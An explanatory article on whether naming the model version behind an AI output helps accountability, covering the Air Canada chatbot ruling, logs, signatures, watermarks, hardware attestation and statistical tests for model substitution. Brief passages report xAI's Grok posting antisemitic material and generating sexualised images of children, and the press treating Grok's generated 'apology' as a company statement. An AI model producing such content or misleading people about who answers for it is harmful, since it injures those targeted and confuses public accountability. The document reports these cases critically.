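# Does naming the model version behind an AI output help hold anyone accountable?

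## What does it mean to attribute an output to a model version?

Version attribution is a record or statement that a particular version of an AI model produced a particular output, such as text, code or an image. A company might keep that record in its server logs, a programmer might write it into a project's history, and an investigator might put it in an incident report. Supporters think such records help people trace a fault, fix it and work out who should pay. Critics think the records name a product where they should name a company or a person. Much of this disagreement arises because people use the words "model" and "responsible" loosely.

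In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the chatbot's answer, customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but another page on the website ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt spent $1,630.36 on two flights, applied in time and got no refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay. The tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), records that the airline gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the chatbot may have been a script with canned answers.

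Suppose an airline builds the same chatbot today on a large language model, an AI trained on huge amounts of text to generate more text. There are now at least four parties. The provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, develops the model or AI system and supplies it to others. A hosting company may run the model on its own cloud. Anthropic's documentation page *Model IDs and versioning* lists separate identifier formats for Claude models on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and OpenAI's models became available through Amazon in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The airline is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own product, service or work. The customer who types the question is the user.

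In practice, one organisation can both develop and deploy a model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank that licenses a provider's model and then trains it further on its own customer-service transcripts. The bank is still the deployer, but it has also made a new model. Writers also define "deployer" differently. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any organisation that runs AI systems for users, including OpenAI and Microsoft, and notes that one deployer can serve another. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) follows the EU's AI Act, under which someone who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer. It reports that a public incident database had listed hackers as deployers alongside Meta, whose system the hackers had exploited.

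### What "the model" can refer to

Each of these parties could say "the model got it wrong" and mean something different.

In the strict sense, a model version is one fixed set of trained weights, released or used under its own identifier. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and the software uses to turn an input into an output. The identifier `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` refers to one such set, and Anthropic promises not to change those weights while the identifier exists.

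An alias is a product or API name that the provider can point at different model versions over time. (An API is the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model.) For example, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated version in that line. OpenAI released or updated its alias `chat-latest` on four dates between May and August 2026, so an airline that logged "chat-latest" throughout that summer would have recorded one name for what may be four different models. Google Cloud's *model versions* page describes aliases that move to each new stable version automatically. A reader can't tell from a name's form whether it is an alias. `claude-sonnet-4-6` has the same form as `claude-sonnet-4-5` but names one fixed version, because Anthropic dropped the dates from its version names.

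People also say "the model" when they mean the whole AI system, which includes the model, its system prompt, filters, tools, serving software and interface. The system prompt is the standing instructions that a provider or deployer places before the user's input. The refund chatbot's system prompt might contain the airline's fare rules, and a tool might fetch the current prices. Any of these other parts can change while the model's weights stay the same. Anthropic, for example, warns that it may update the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the step that picks each next word) without changing a model's identifier. It says such an update is the most likely cause if a previously stable model starts behaving oddly.

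The ambiguity matters when something goes badly wrong. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, spent hours posting antisemitic material on X. Harwell and Tiku, in *Grok’s Nazi tirade sparks debate*, considered whether xAI had changed the training data, the sources Grok drew on, the adjustments based on human feedback, or the written instructions. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that xAI had quietly started serving the new Grok 4 before announcing it, but could not be sure because the company had said so little. Everybody knew that Grok had produced the posts, but the product name did not identify the version or the rest of the system behind them.

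### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

"Responsible" is no tidier. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, moral responsibility overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness, causality and the duties of a role. For the refund chatbot, the question "who is responsible?" contains at least these four:

- What caused the false refund terms to appear?
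- Who deserves blame for them?
- Who has a legal duty to pay?
- Who must explain what happened and put it right?

The cause of a faulty output might be the model's weights, an out-of-date policy that an employee pasted into the system prompt, or a lookup tool that returned the wrong page. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. System factors include training data, system prompts and the code around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information that reaches the system. Cognitive errors are the visible mistakes themselves, such as overlooking an input, though the paper notes that the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. Only some of these causes carry over to other customers who use the same weights.

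Causing a harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition, under which a moral agent is to blame for a harm when that agent caused it through a faulty action. An airline manager who launched the chatbot without checking any refund answers might be to blame by this definition. A provider that had told its customers to check policy answers might not be, even if its weights generated the false sentence. The weights can't be to blame, because they are not a moral agent.

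Liability is a legal duty to pay or otherwise answer for harm, and a party can be liable without being to blame. Cooper and colleagues explain that under strict liability, a party must compensate victims even if nobody has shown that it behaved badly. The rule is meant to give whoever is best placed to prevent the harm a strong motive to do so.

Accountability here means an identifiable party's duty to explain an outcome, repair it and bear the consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens, on whom Cooper and colleagues draw, treats it as a relation between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a regulator or a journalist. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain itself to the forum and may face sanctions. Anyone who claims that a system is accountable should therefore be able to say who answers, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. In the Moffatt dispute, Air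 Canada offered some explanation and promised a repair without accepting liability. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the airline's chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund, and it later argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot displayed.

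A version label is direct evidence only about the cause of an output. If the airline's log shows which version generated the refund terms, an engineer can send that version the same question and see whether the error comes back. The label doesn't show whether the airline tested the chatbot, what its contract with the provider requires, or whose job it is to answer the customer's email. Still, a lawyer who knows the version can look up what the provider published about that version's weaknesses and ask whether the airline read it. To do this, the lawyer also needs other records and a person or company to question.

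### Nissenbaum's barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described an older form of this problem in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. One of her central cases was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine involved in deaths and injuries at several hospitals and clinics. She argued that as institutions handed important work to computers, there would be more and more harms for which nobody took responsibility. She attributed this to four barriers to accountability: many hands, "bugs", blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later revisited these barriers for machine learning.

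The barrier known as "many hands" arises when so many people contribute to a system that nobody can match a harm to a decision. In a software company, no single person controls every choice. Teams build separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may be faulty too. Machine learning makes this worse because developers now reuse whole trained models. Many people contributed to the airline's chatbot, including those who built one of its components before the airline was involved.

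Nissenbaum complained that people in the industry spoke of bugs as natural hazards, inevitable in any large program and so nobody's fault. This excuse is more plausible for machine learning, because a statistical model will be wrong some of the time. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with 94% accuracy. If it performs as promised, its makers can attribute every missed tumour to the expected 6% error rate. But people chose to accept that rate, and a patient whose tumour was missed has no one to ask about the choice.

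Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but intends nothing. She also thought that people who had found one explanation for an injury tended to stop looking for the humans behind it. Cooper and colleagues think this habit is growing stronger as developers describe their systems as intelligent. They object even to the well-intended phrase "accountable algorithms", because it implies that the algorithm itself is accountable.

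"Ownership without liability" describes how the software industry claimed strong property rights over its products while using licence terms to disclaim liability for the damage they might do. Customers once accepted these terms by opening the box and now accept them by clicking. Cooper and colleagues add that firms cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. They also argue that manufacturers can make a scapegoat of the human user, and give the example of Tesla and the accidents involving its Autopilot.

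A version label seems to help with the problem of many hands, since it at least gives investigators a place to start. But it may make the problem of blaming the computer worse, because it gives people something more specific to blame. "Version 4.5 made a mistake" sounds as though somebody has looked into it, whereas "the computer made a mistake" sounds like an evasion.

### What people think the label is for

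One camp cares most about traceability. Ojewale and colleagues observe that after a harm, organisations often can't reconstruct which version was live or who approved it. In their banking scenario, a chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and the complaint surfaces months later. Reviewers need to know which version was running that day, which prompt templates and settings it used, and who approved it. In many companies that information is spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to give the exact model and system version, so that investigators can group failures of the same system and re-run the ones that matter. Chan and colleagues compare identifiers for AI systems to an aircraft's tail number, which links to its maintenance and incident history, and to the serial numbers that make product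 recalls possible. This camp accepts that a version record helps establish only causes, because nobody can establish fault or fix anything without first finding out what happened.

Others expect the label to draw attention to the wrong thing. In *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, Ball (2026) describes how Reuters and then other news outlets reported that xAI was fixing lapses in its safeguards after Grok had generated sexualised images of children. The reports were based on text that Grok generated after a user asked for a "heartfelt apology". xAI had made no such announcement, and its press office had sent a three-word stock reply. The writer Parker Molloy called this framing a gift to companies that would rather not answer for their products. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) similarly criticises laws and safety frameworks that locate the risk in the model. Drawing on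 the sociologist Bruno Latour's discussion of whether guns or people kill, it argues that responsibility must be traced through the whole association of people and technology, including the people whose judgment went into the model. On this view, a version number precisely identifies just one part of that association. The Grok case involves a product name rather than a version, though, and experiments are needed to show whether naming a model shifts blame.

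Some proposals would keep the version record but require a responsible party to be attached to it. *AICID* (2026) proposes identifiers for AI systems that write scientific papers. Each entry would give the model's name and version, and no one could create it without a verified human operator, whom others could hold to account if the paper contained fabricated data. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) would tie each AI agent's identifier to its model version and configuration, and would also require a human owner who bears "genuine accountability". But naming one responsible party may not be enough. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk can arise from how different companies' components interact, and that the organisation using the result may never hear of it. It would divide responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have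 prevented. For the refund chatbot, a single-owner rule might yield the name of one manager at the airline. Under divided responsibility, the airline would still answer first, but what the provider and anyone who had adapted the model in between knew about how it handled refund questions would also matter.

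## How can a model version be recorded with an output?

When the refund chatbot answers a customer, the answer passes through the provider's server, perhaps a hosting company's, and then the airline's own website. Software at any step can record a model's name. How reliable that record is later depends mostly on whose software made it and how easily someone could have changed it since.

### Fields, logs and model cards

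Most model APIs return each answer in a structured document with a field, usually called `model`, that holds a model identifier. The provider's server fills in this field, and the airline's software can store it or discard it. The customer sees only the chat window and normally never gets the identifier. If the airline requested the model by an alias, the field may hold the dated identifier behind that alias, so an airline that logs only the name it requested can permanently lose the record of which version answered.

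The field is unsigned text and shows only that some server returned that name. Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, points out that a company reselling access to several models could pass a request to a cheaper one and bill for the one the customer chose. Outsiders can test for such switches, but an ordinary response doesn't prove whether one occurred.

A server log keeps the name for longer. For each answer, the airline's log might hold the time, a session number, the `model` field, the settings and the text of the exchange. The provider keeps its own log. Employees can read these records and a court can order a company to produce them, but the customer can't look them up. Companies can also edit ordinary logs. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, notes that such logs are often unsigned and that their format varies between systems. Flores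 expects that if the parties disagree after an incident, the account of whoever controlled the servers will prevail.

A log entry can also point, by link or identifier, to a model card, which is the provider's description of a model. The card is usually public and typically covers the model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. It is not evidence that the version produced the answer, and one card may cover several versions. The provider can also edit the page after an incident, so it's safer for the airline to store a dated copy than only a link.

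Programmers also record models in Git, the software most projects use to track their history. Git stores each change as a "commit" with a short message, and a programmer or a coding tool can end that message with a tag naming the model. Anthropic's tool Claude Code, for example, has added lines such as `Co-Authored-By: Claude Sonnet 4.5`. Anyone with access to the project can read the tag years later, and for open-source software that means everyone. But the programmer can delete the line or type in a different model. The tag doesn't show which lines of code the model wrote, and "Claude Sonnet 4.5" is less exact than a dated identifier. Linux developers have argued over whether to ask for such a tag.

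### Hashes and signatures

All of these records are easy to alter. Two cryptographic tools make alteration detectable.

A hash function turns any text or file into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. Most of the schemes below use SHA-256, whose hashes are 256 bits long, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash. Changing "within 90 days" to "within 30 days" gives a completely different one, and nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs that share a SHA-256 hash. Someone who stored the hash of an answer in June can therefore tell in October whether a copy is exact.

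Git identifies each commit by a hash that covers its message. If somebody later edits a model tag in the message, the commit's hash changes and no longer matches the copies on other developers' machines. This makes later tampering detectable, but it doesn't reveal whether the programmer originally typed the wrong model.

A digital signature shows who vouched for the data, which a hash can't do because anyone can compute one. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key to keep secret and a public key to publish. The signing software combines the private key with the data, or with a hash of it, to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the data. The check fails if even one character has changed, and only someone with the private key can make a signature that passes.

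A signature links a record to whoever holds the key, so a signed version record points to a party as well as a product. This partly answers the complaint that version labels name only a product. The verifier still has to find out whose key it is, usually from a certificate or the signer's own web domain. People can also sign false statements. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), allows for this by ending each type of claim about a model with "as attested by identity A". Readers decide whether they trust A before they check the signature, and they stop trusting A if A turns out to have lied.

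### Marks that travel with the content

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed provenance metadata. A program that generates a picture writes a "manifest", which contains statements about how the picture was made and a hash of its content. The program signs the manifest with its maker's key and usually embeds it in the file. Anyone who receives the file can check the signature and recompute the hash. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the signer made those statements about that exact picture. The manifest can include the name and version of the generating software, but the signer decides how precise to be, and the check can pass whether the manifest gives a dated model identifier or only a product name.

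Under a European code of practice from June 2026, AI providers that join should use signed metadata together with an invisible watermark. The code doesn't name C2PA, but according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, no other technology meets the metadata requirement. The metadata must state whether AI generated or manipulated the content. Further detail about the origin is optional, so a provider could comply without naming a model version.

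Metadata is also easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot or copies a chatbot's answer into an email. Signatories to the code must preserve existing marks where technically feasible, and their terms and conditions must forbid users from deliberately removing them, but neither rule keeps the metadata in a screenshot.

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it survives some copying that destroys metadata. A provider can add one to text as the model picks each word. In a well-known design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary in half, then makes the words in one half, often called the green list, more likely to be picked. The split looks random without the key, but a detector that has the key can count the green words. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 would be green, give or take 7 or so. A count of 140 or more would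 happen by luck less than once in ten million texts.

This simple watermark gives only a yes or a no. To identify the model version, the provider can use a separate key for each version and run the detector with every key in turn, or it can number its versions and write the number into the text in binary. For the binary method, the software assigns each position in the text to one binary digit, favouring the green half where the digit is 1 and the other half where it is 0. Eight digits are enough for 256 versions, but in a 200-word answer each digit then depends on about 25 words, so the detector makes more mistakes. All these watermarks are hard to fit into short answers, or into answers with only one sensible wording, such as a fare code.

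Normally only someone with the key can read a watermark. Under the European code, providers must offer the public a free way to check content. IPTC says fact checkers currently have to upload images by hand to each provider's system, and signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. A match shows that whoever ran the sampling software had the key. The key is in that software, not in the weights, so a provider could put one version's watermark on another version's text, by mistake or on purpose. Rewording the text also weakens the watermark.

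### Signing the model file

Companies already sign model files. CoSAI recommends a signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces. The producer hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature is stored with the model as a separate file, and anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and compare them with the manifest.

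The producer also has to protect its signing key, because anyone who stole it could sign a harmful model. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, reduces this risk with certificates that expire quickly. OpenSSF's format accepts both these and ordinary certificates. NVIDIA, the chip company, has used the format since March 2025 to sign all of its own models in its NGC catalogue.

NVIDIA signs models just before publication. CoSAI sees value in signing both at the end of training and at release, because an insider could tamper with the model in between. A signature helps a producer that is blamed for a tampered copy, but it doesn't defend one that signed a badly tested model. CoSAI is therefore wrong to argue that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures", and it says itself that signing doesn't guarantee performance or fairness.

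The producer signs a model file once, before customers use the model. A bank that downloads the weights and runs them itself can use the signature to check the files, but an airline that uses a hosted API never receives the files, so it can't check them. Even the bank can't use the file's signature to show later which of its models wrote a particular letter, because that requires a signature on the letter itself.

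### Signing each output

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes joining these two kinds of signature into a chain. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It has not been adopted as a standard. Drafts are valid for at most six months, and this one expired on 2 October 2026.

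Each record in the chain contains the hash of the record before it. The first record covers the training data. The provider hashes every document, then hashes those hashes together in pairs until one is left, a structure known as a Merkle tree. This lets the provider prove that a given document was in the set without revealing the others. The second record covers the weights. If the provider compresses the model to run it more cheaply, another record ties the compressed copy to the original. A deployment record then ties the weights' hash to a signing key on one service, which signs every answer with that key. An auditor could start from an answer and work back to the training data, checking a signature at each step.

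Sharif justified the proposal partly by saying that no production system signed each output in a way that bound it to "specific model versions and training data". This needs some qualification because several companies already use some form of signing.

- Phala's *Confidential AI API*, documentation that was online by February 2025, describes a hosted service that signs all of its results.
- EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* covers a service called EigenAI that signs every response. The signature covers a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output.
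- Kimi, the API of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can sign a confirmation that it accepted a request for a named model at a given time. The check uses the model's name, the time, a random number and the signature, but not the answer, so it can't show what the model wrote.

In August 2026 Flores wrote in another Internet-Draft that they knew of no provider that signed its responses. Phala and EigenLabs are counterexamples. Sharif's narrower statement holds up better. EigenLabs signs a model name that it copies from the response's own `model` field. The signed message contains no hash of the weights and nothing about training data. For the model, a valid signature therefore proves only that EigenLabs signed that name, although EigenLabs tells customers it proves that "the specific model, prompt, and output are authentic".

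Another weakness of the EigenLabs format is that it joins its four parts without separators, so its own example reads `1gpt-oss-120b-f16HelloWorldAI response here`. The same signature would be valid whether the user typed "HelloWorld" and the model answered "AI response here", or the user typed "Hello" and the model answered "WorldAI response here". That could matter in a dispute over who wrote which words.

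Phala relies on secure hardware, a protected area of a chip designed to keep the machine's operator from tampering with it. According to Cohere, a model provider with a similar product, the hardware measures the software at startup and signs the measurement with keys built into the chip. This signed evidence is called an attestation. Phala's gateway, which forwards requests to the machines that run the models, issues a signed receipt with hashes of the request and response and a pointer to evidence about the machine that answered. Phala marks each claim about that machine as asserted, refuted or unknown. It says the origin of the weights is "not generally proven" and that customers should treat "unknown" as unproven.

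According to Phala's *Verify signature*, customers must also check the receipts themselves, because ordinary client software doesn't, and fetching a receipt requires the account credentials used to make the request. If an airline used this service, its passengers could not get the receipt without the airline's help.

In a July 2026 Internet-Draft, Tsyrulnikov proposed a common format for receipts from secure hardware. These receipts include a hash of the model, but Tsyrulnikov warns that the hash alone doesn't prove that the machine loaded or ran the model's files. The hardware usually takes its measurement when the software starts, not for each answer. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) adds a different safeguard by letting other machines repeat a disputed request under identical conditions and compare the results byte for byte.

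Removing a signature is simpler for an attacker than forging one. Flores borrows a remedy from email, where a domain can announce that it signs all its messages. A provider would declare in a public register that it signs all its answers, and software would then reject any unsigned answer under that provider's name. No such register is operating yet.

### The AEX protocol

In *AEX*, Guan (2026) has the more modest aim of showing which request a response belongs to. AEX, short for Attestation Extension, does this by adding a signature to existing model APIs.

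The client turns on signing with one extra field in the request. It also chooses whether the signature covers the whole request, all except certain fields, or only certain fields. If it chooses only certain fields, the signature also covers which of those were absent, so that software between the client and the service can't add one undetected. The service puts the chosen parts into a standard layout and hashes them. It then hashes the response, signs both hashes and returns them with the response. The client repeats the hashing on its own copies and compares the results with the signed hashes.

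Many chatbots send their answers in pieces as the model writes them, and signing each piece separately would not reveal a missing one. AEX uses a running hash instead. Leaving out some fixed labels, the calculation is:

```
link 0 = hash(request hash, effective request hash)
link i = hash(link i-1, hash(i, piece i))
```

The "effective request" is the request the service acted on, which may differ from what the client sent. Each link depends on all the earlier ones, and the signature covers the last link. Dropping, changing or reordering any piece changes the last link.

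Companies also have good reasons to alter requests before forwarding them. The airline's server might add the fare rules to a customer's question. Under AEX, the airline could sign a receipt that links the hash of the request it received to the hash of the one it sent on. A verifier could then see that the airline had changed the request, but not what it had added. This may be the most useful part of the design for accountability, because it records which company changed the request.

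Guan acknowledges that the signature doesn't prove that the answer is true, that no hidden prompt influenced it, or that the service used any particular set of weights. The signature covers the whole response, including the `model` field if there is one, so nobody can change the name in transit. But the signer may have entered the wrong name. An intermediary misled by its own supplier could also sign the wrong version in good faith.

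Guan tested AEX on one computer with simulated model responses. All 100 timed runs passed, and in the simplest case verification took about half a millisecond. The computation required seems unlikely to be the main obstacle, but we can't tell from this test how AEX would behave across real providers.

### A signed record for one answer

Suppose that on 18 June 2026 the airline's chatbot tells a customer that she can claim a bereavement fare within 90 days, which is false. The provider signs each answer, using fields close to those in Sharif's draft, and the airline's server supplies a random number with every request. The record might look like this, with invented values:

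```
signer:         provider.example
key id:         serving-key-0031
signed at:      2026-06-18 14:02:11 UTC
model:          atlas-2-2026-04-02
weights hash:   7be1...40c9
request hash:   c58a...e312
output hash:    91d4...0b7f
random number:  5f0c...a26e
signature:      MEUCIQ...
```

The airline refuses the refund, and in October an expert examines the record.

| Statement | Can the expert confirm it? | Basis |
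|---|---|---|
| The stored answer is the one that the key's holder signed | Yes | The answer's hash matches and the signature passes |
| The signer linked that answer to this request | Yes, if the airline kept the full request | The request's hash matches |
| The key belonged to the provider | Only with outside evidence | A certificate, or a saved copy of the provider's list of keys |
| The provider signed after the airline sent the request | Yes, if the airline logged the random number | Nobody could have predicted the number |
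| The provider signed at 14:02 on 18 June | No | The signer's word, unless an independent timestamping service also signed |
| `atlas-2-2026-04-02` wrote the answer | No | The signer's word |
| The server was running weights with this hash | No | The signer's word |

If the provider has published the weights, the expert can hash them and confirm that `7be1...40c9` matches that version. That would show that the provider named a real file, but not that its server loaded it. Sharif's deployment record can include evidence from secure hardware to help show which file the server loaded, subject to the limits that Tsyrulnikov describes. If the `model` line held an alias such as `atlas-2`, the signature would show only that one of the versions behind the alias produced the output, even if the provider signed honestly.

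The request hash is useful to the airline but of little use to the customer. The airline's server sent the provider a system prompt, the fare rules and the earlier conversation along with her question. She has only the question, so she can't reproduce the hash. The record doesn't mention the airline, and if the fare rules in the prompt were out of date, the expert can find that out only from the airline's copy of the request.

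The delay also makes the signature harder to check. Sharif recommends that providers replace these signing keys at least monthly and take an old key off the public list after another 30 days. By October the June key would be in the provider's archive, so the expert would have to ask the provider for it unless someone had saved a copy.

A provider takes a risk by signing a false version name because, Flores argues, the deceived party keeps the signed statement, while the company could deny an unsigned one. This should give a provider some reason to be careful with the `model` line, at least where other evidence might expose a false name. But Flores also points out that a provider can report its key stolen, which invalidates every signature made with that key, and outsiders can't tell a real theft from a false report. Flores therefore advises checking each signature on arrival and keeping the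 result with the provider's key list from that day. In the refund case, only the airline could do this, since the customer never receives the signed record.

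## Can an outsider check that the named model produced the output?

In the signed record of the airline's answer, the only evidence for the `model` line was the provider's own claim. An outsider who doubts it can query the service many times, without anyone's permission, and check whether it answers as the named model would. This can show only how likely it is that the service is running that model. Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs can give stronger evidence, but only if the company running the model cooperates.

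### Why the name can be wrong

Large models are expensive to run, so a company that sells access to one can save money by answering with a smaller or older model and charging for the original. It can also quantise the model, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. A quantised copy behaves much like the original, but not identically.

Names can also go wrong without any fraud, through a moved alias or a supplier's false name that a reseller passes on.

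In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves one model) run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each was supposed to serve one of four Llama models. Meta has published these models' weights, so the researchers could compare the endpoints' answers with those of a genuine copy. Eleven of the 31 endpoints deviated from Meta's weights. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and discloses this in the paper. The results don't show what these companies serve today.

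"Shadow APIs" unofficially resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the provider doesn't offer them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 of these services and found their addresses in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Any of those papers may name a model that didn't produce its results.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three of these services, using a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of questions and matches the answers to a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed. Two sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model with public weights. But some of the failures don't look like attempts to save money, since one endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched the larger and more expensive GPT-5. The tool was also wrong about 4% of the time on endpoints the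 researchers had set up themselves, and the three services may not be typical of the other 14.

Even a correct name did not guarantee normal behaviour. All three services passed the fingerprint check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% on Google's own API to about 37% on theirs. The researchers suspect that the resellers had limited how much the model could reason before answering. If so, a log that correctly named Gemini 2.5 Flash would still mislead anyone investigating a wrong diagnosis.

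Individuals who don't clearly identify themselves run 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. A customer who proved that a service had switched models might have nobody to complain to.

### How a statistical test works

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies of the same model can answer the same question differently. A single mismatch therefore doesn't show that the service is running a different model. To check, a tester collects many answers from the service and many from a trusted copy of the named model, then works out whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain.

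Suppose the tester asks each of them to flip a coin ten times. The reference copy answers "heads" nine times and "tails" once. The service answers "heads" four times and "tails" six times. Gao and colleagues measure the gap with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

```
MMD = E[k(x, x')] + E[k(y, y')] - 2 E[k(x, y)]
```

Here x and x' are answers from the reference copy, y and y' are answers from the service, k scores how alike two answers are, and E is the average over all pairs. For coin flips, k can be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The averages are then:

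- within the reference copy: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
- within the service: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52
- between the two: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42

So the MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.42 = 0.50. It would be 0 if both had given "heads" equally often. (This calculation also pairs each answer with itself. Leaving those pairs out, as is usual, gives 0.43 and doesn't change the outcome of the test.)

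To judge whether 0.50 is large, the tester shuffles all 20 answers together, splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates the MMD. If the service is running the reference model, the original split should look like any other random split. About 5.7% of random splits give an MMD of 0.50 or more.

Before starting, the tester must choose a false-alarm rate, which is how often the test may flag a service that is identical to the reference. At the common rate of 5%, this service narrowly passes, although its answers look very different. With 20 answers from each side in the same proportions, only about 0.2% of deals would have given a gap this large, and the service would have failed.

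Real tests use longer answers. Gao and colleagues score two texts by counting the positions where both have the same token (a word or piece of a word). "You can apply within 90 days" and "You may apply within 90 days" match at five of six positions, but adding "Yes" to the start of one leaves no matches. The score is crude, but in simulations it needed fewer samples than the alternatives they tried. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test's median detection rate for quantised or watermarked models was 77%. An audit of a commercial endpoint cost less than a dollar per task.

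Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) had less success with the test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, they tried it on quantised copies of a smaller model. The test detected the copies less than 20% of the time and usually about 5%, which is how often a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag the genuine model. They also found that different serving software could produce false results for the same model.

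The tester also needs a trusted reference to compare the output with. Anyone with suitable hardware can run Llama, but only the provider and its partners can run a closed model such as Claude. A tester can use the provider's own API as the reference when checking a reseller, but not when checking the provider itself. An airline that suspects its provider of switching versions can at most compare this month's answers with last month's. A difference would show that something had changed, but not which version was answering.

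### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answers 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly answers 53. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, turned this into a fingerprint made up of a model's answers to ten one-word tasks, such as naming a colour, an animal or a city, in four languages. Bruckner collected fingerprints for 165 models, for $34.44 in total, and measured the distance between them on a scale from 0 (same proportions of each answer) to 1 (no answers in common). The distance was typically 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between two different models.

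Anyone using such a test has to choose a cut-off distance. At the cut-off where the two error rates are equal, the test rejects the right model 7.3% of the time and accepts a wrong one 7.3% of the time. That is good for a test this cheap, but it is a weak basis for an accusation. If 20 out of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, the test would flag about 19 of those, along with about 72 of the 980 that served the right one, so roughly four out of five flags would be false.

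Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of companies that served the same model. Ten pairs looked suspicious because they were further apart than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. The paper overstates this result when it says that these pairs differ "more than two distinct models typically do". Bruckner acknowledges that updated weights, openly disclosed quantisation or caching could also explain the differences.

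Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, gave answers as similar to those of a public Qwen model as two halves of one model's answers usually are to each other. If the two models share weights, someone who found a fault in one and searched for its name to find other affected products would miss the other.

Bruckner left out models that always reason before answering, because the fingerprint relies on an immediate answer. Fingerprints also change when a provider updates a model, so a tester needs a new reference fingerprint after each update.

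### Honest companies can fail these tests

All of these tests check for differences in behaviour, and a company can change a model's behaviour without changing the model. This is the most serious objection to using the tests as evidence of wrongdoing.

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran five small models and changed only the system prompt, using a single blank space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The weights stayed the same, so any test that reported a different model was wrong. Gao and colleagues' test made this error in 10 of the 15 cases, and another text-based test did so in 8. The blank space alone made three of the five models fail Gao and colleagues' test.

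The refund chatbot would be even harder to test fairly, because its system prompt might contain pages of fare rules. A passenger who compared the chatbot with the model without that prompt would almost certainly find a difference, even if the airline used exactly the version it named.

Wang and colleagues therefore look at which tools a model chooses and ignore its wording. For example, they ask it to schedule a meeting and offer several calendar tools that do the same job under different names. Models have stable preferences among such tools. They repeat 20 tasks like this 50 times each, then compare how often the model picks each tool with the reference model's frequencies, using the same kind of calculation as in the coin example. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models in their collection. It wrongly flagged a correctly named model in only 1 of the 15 system-prompt cases.

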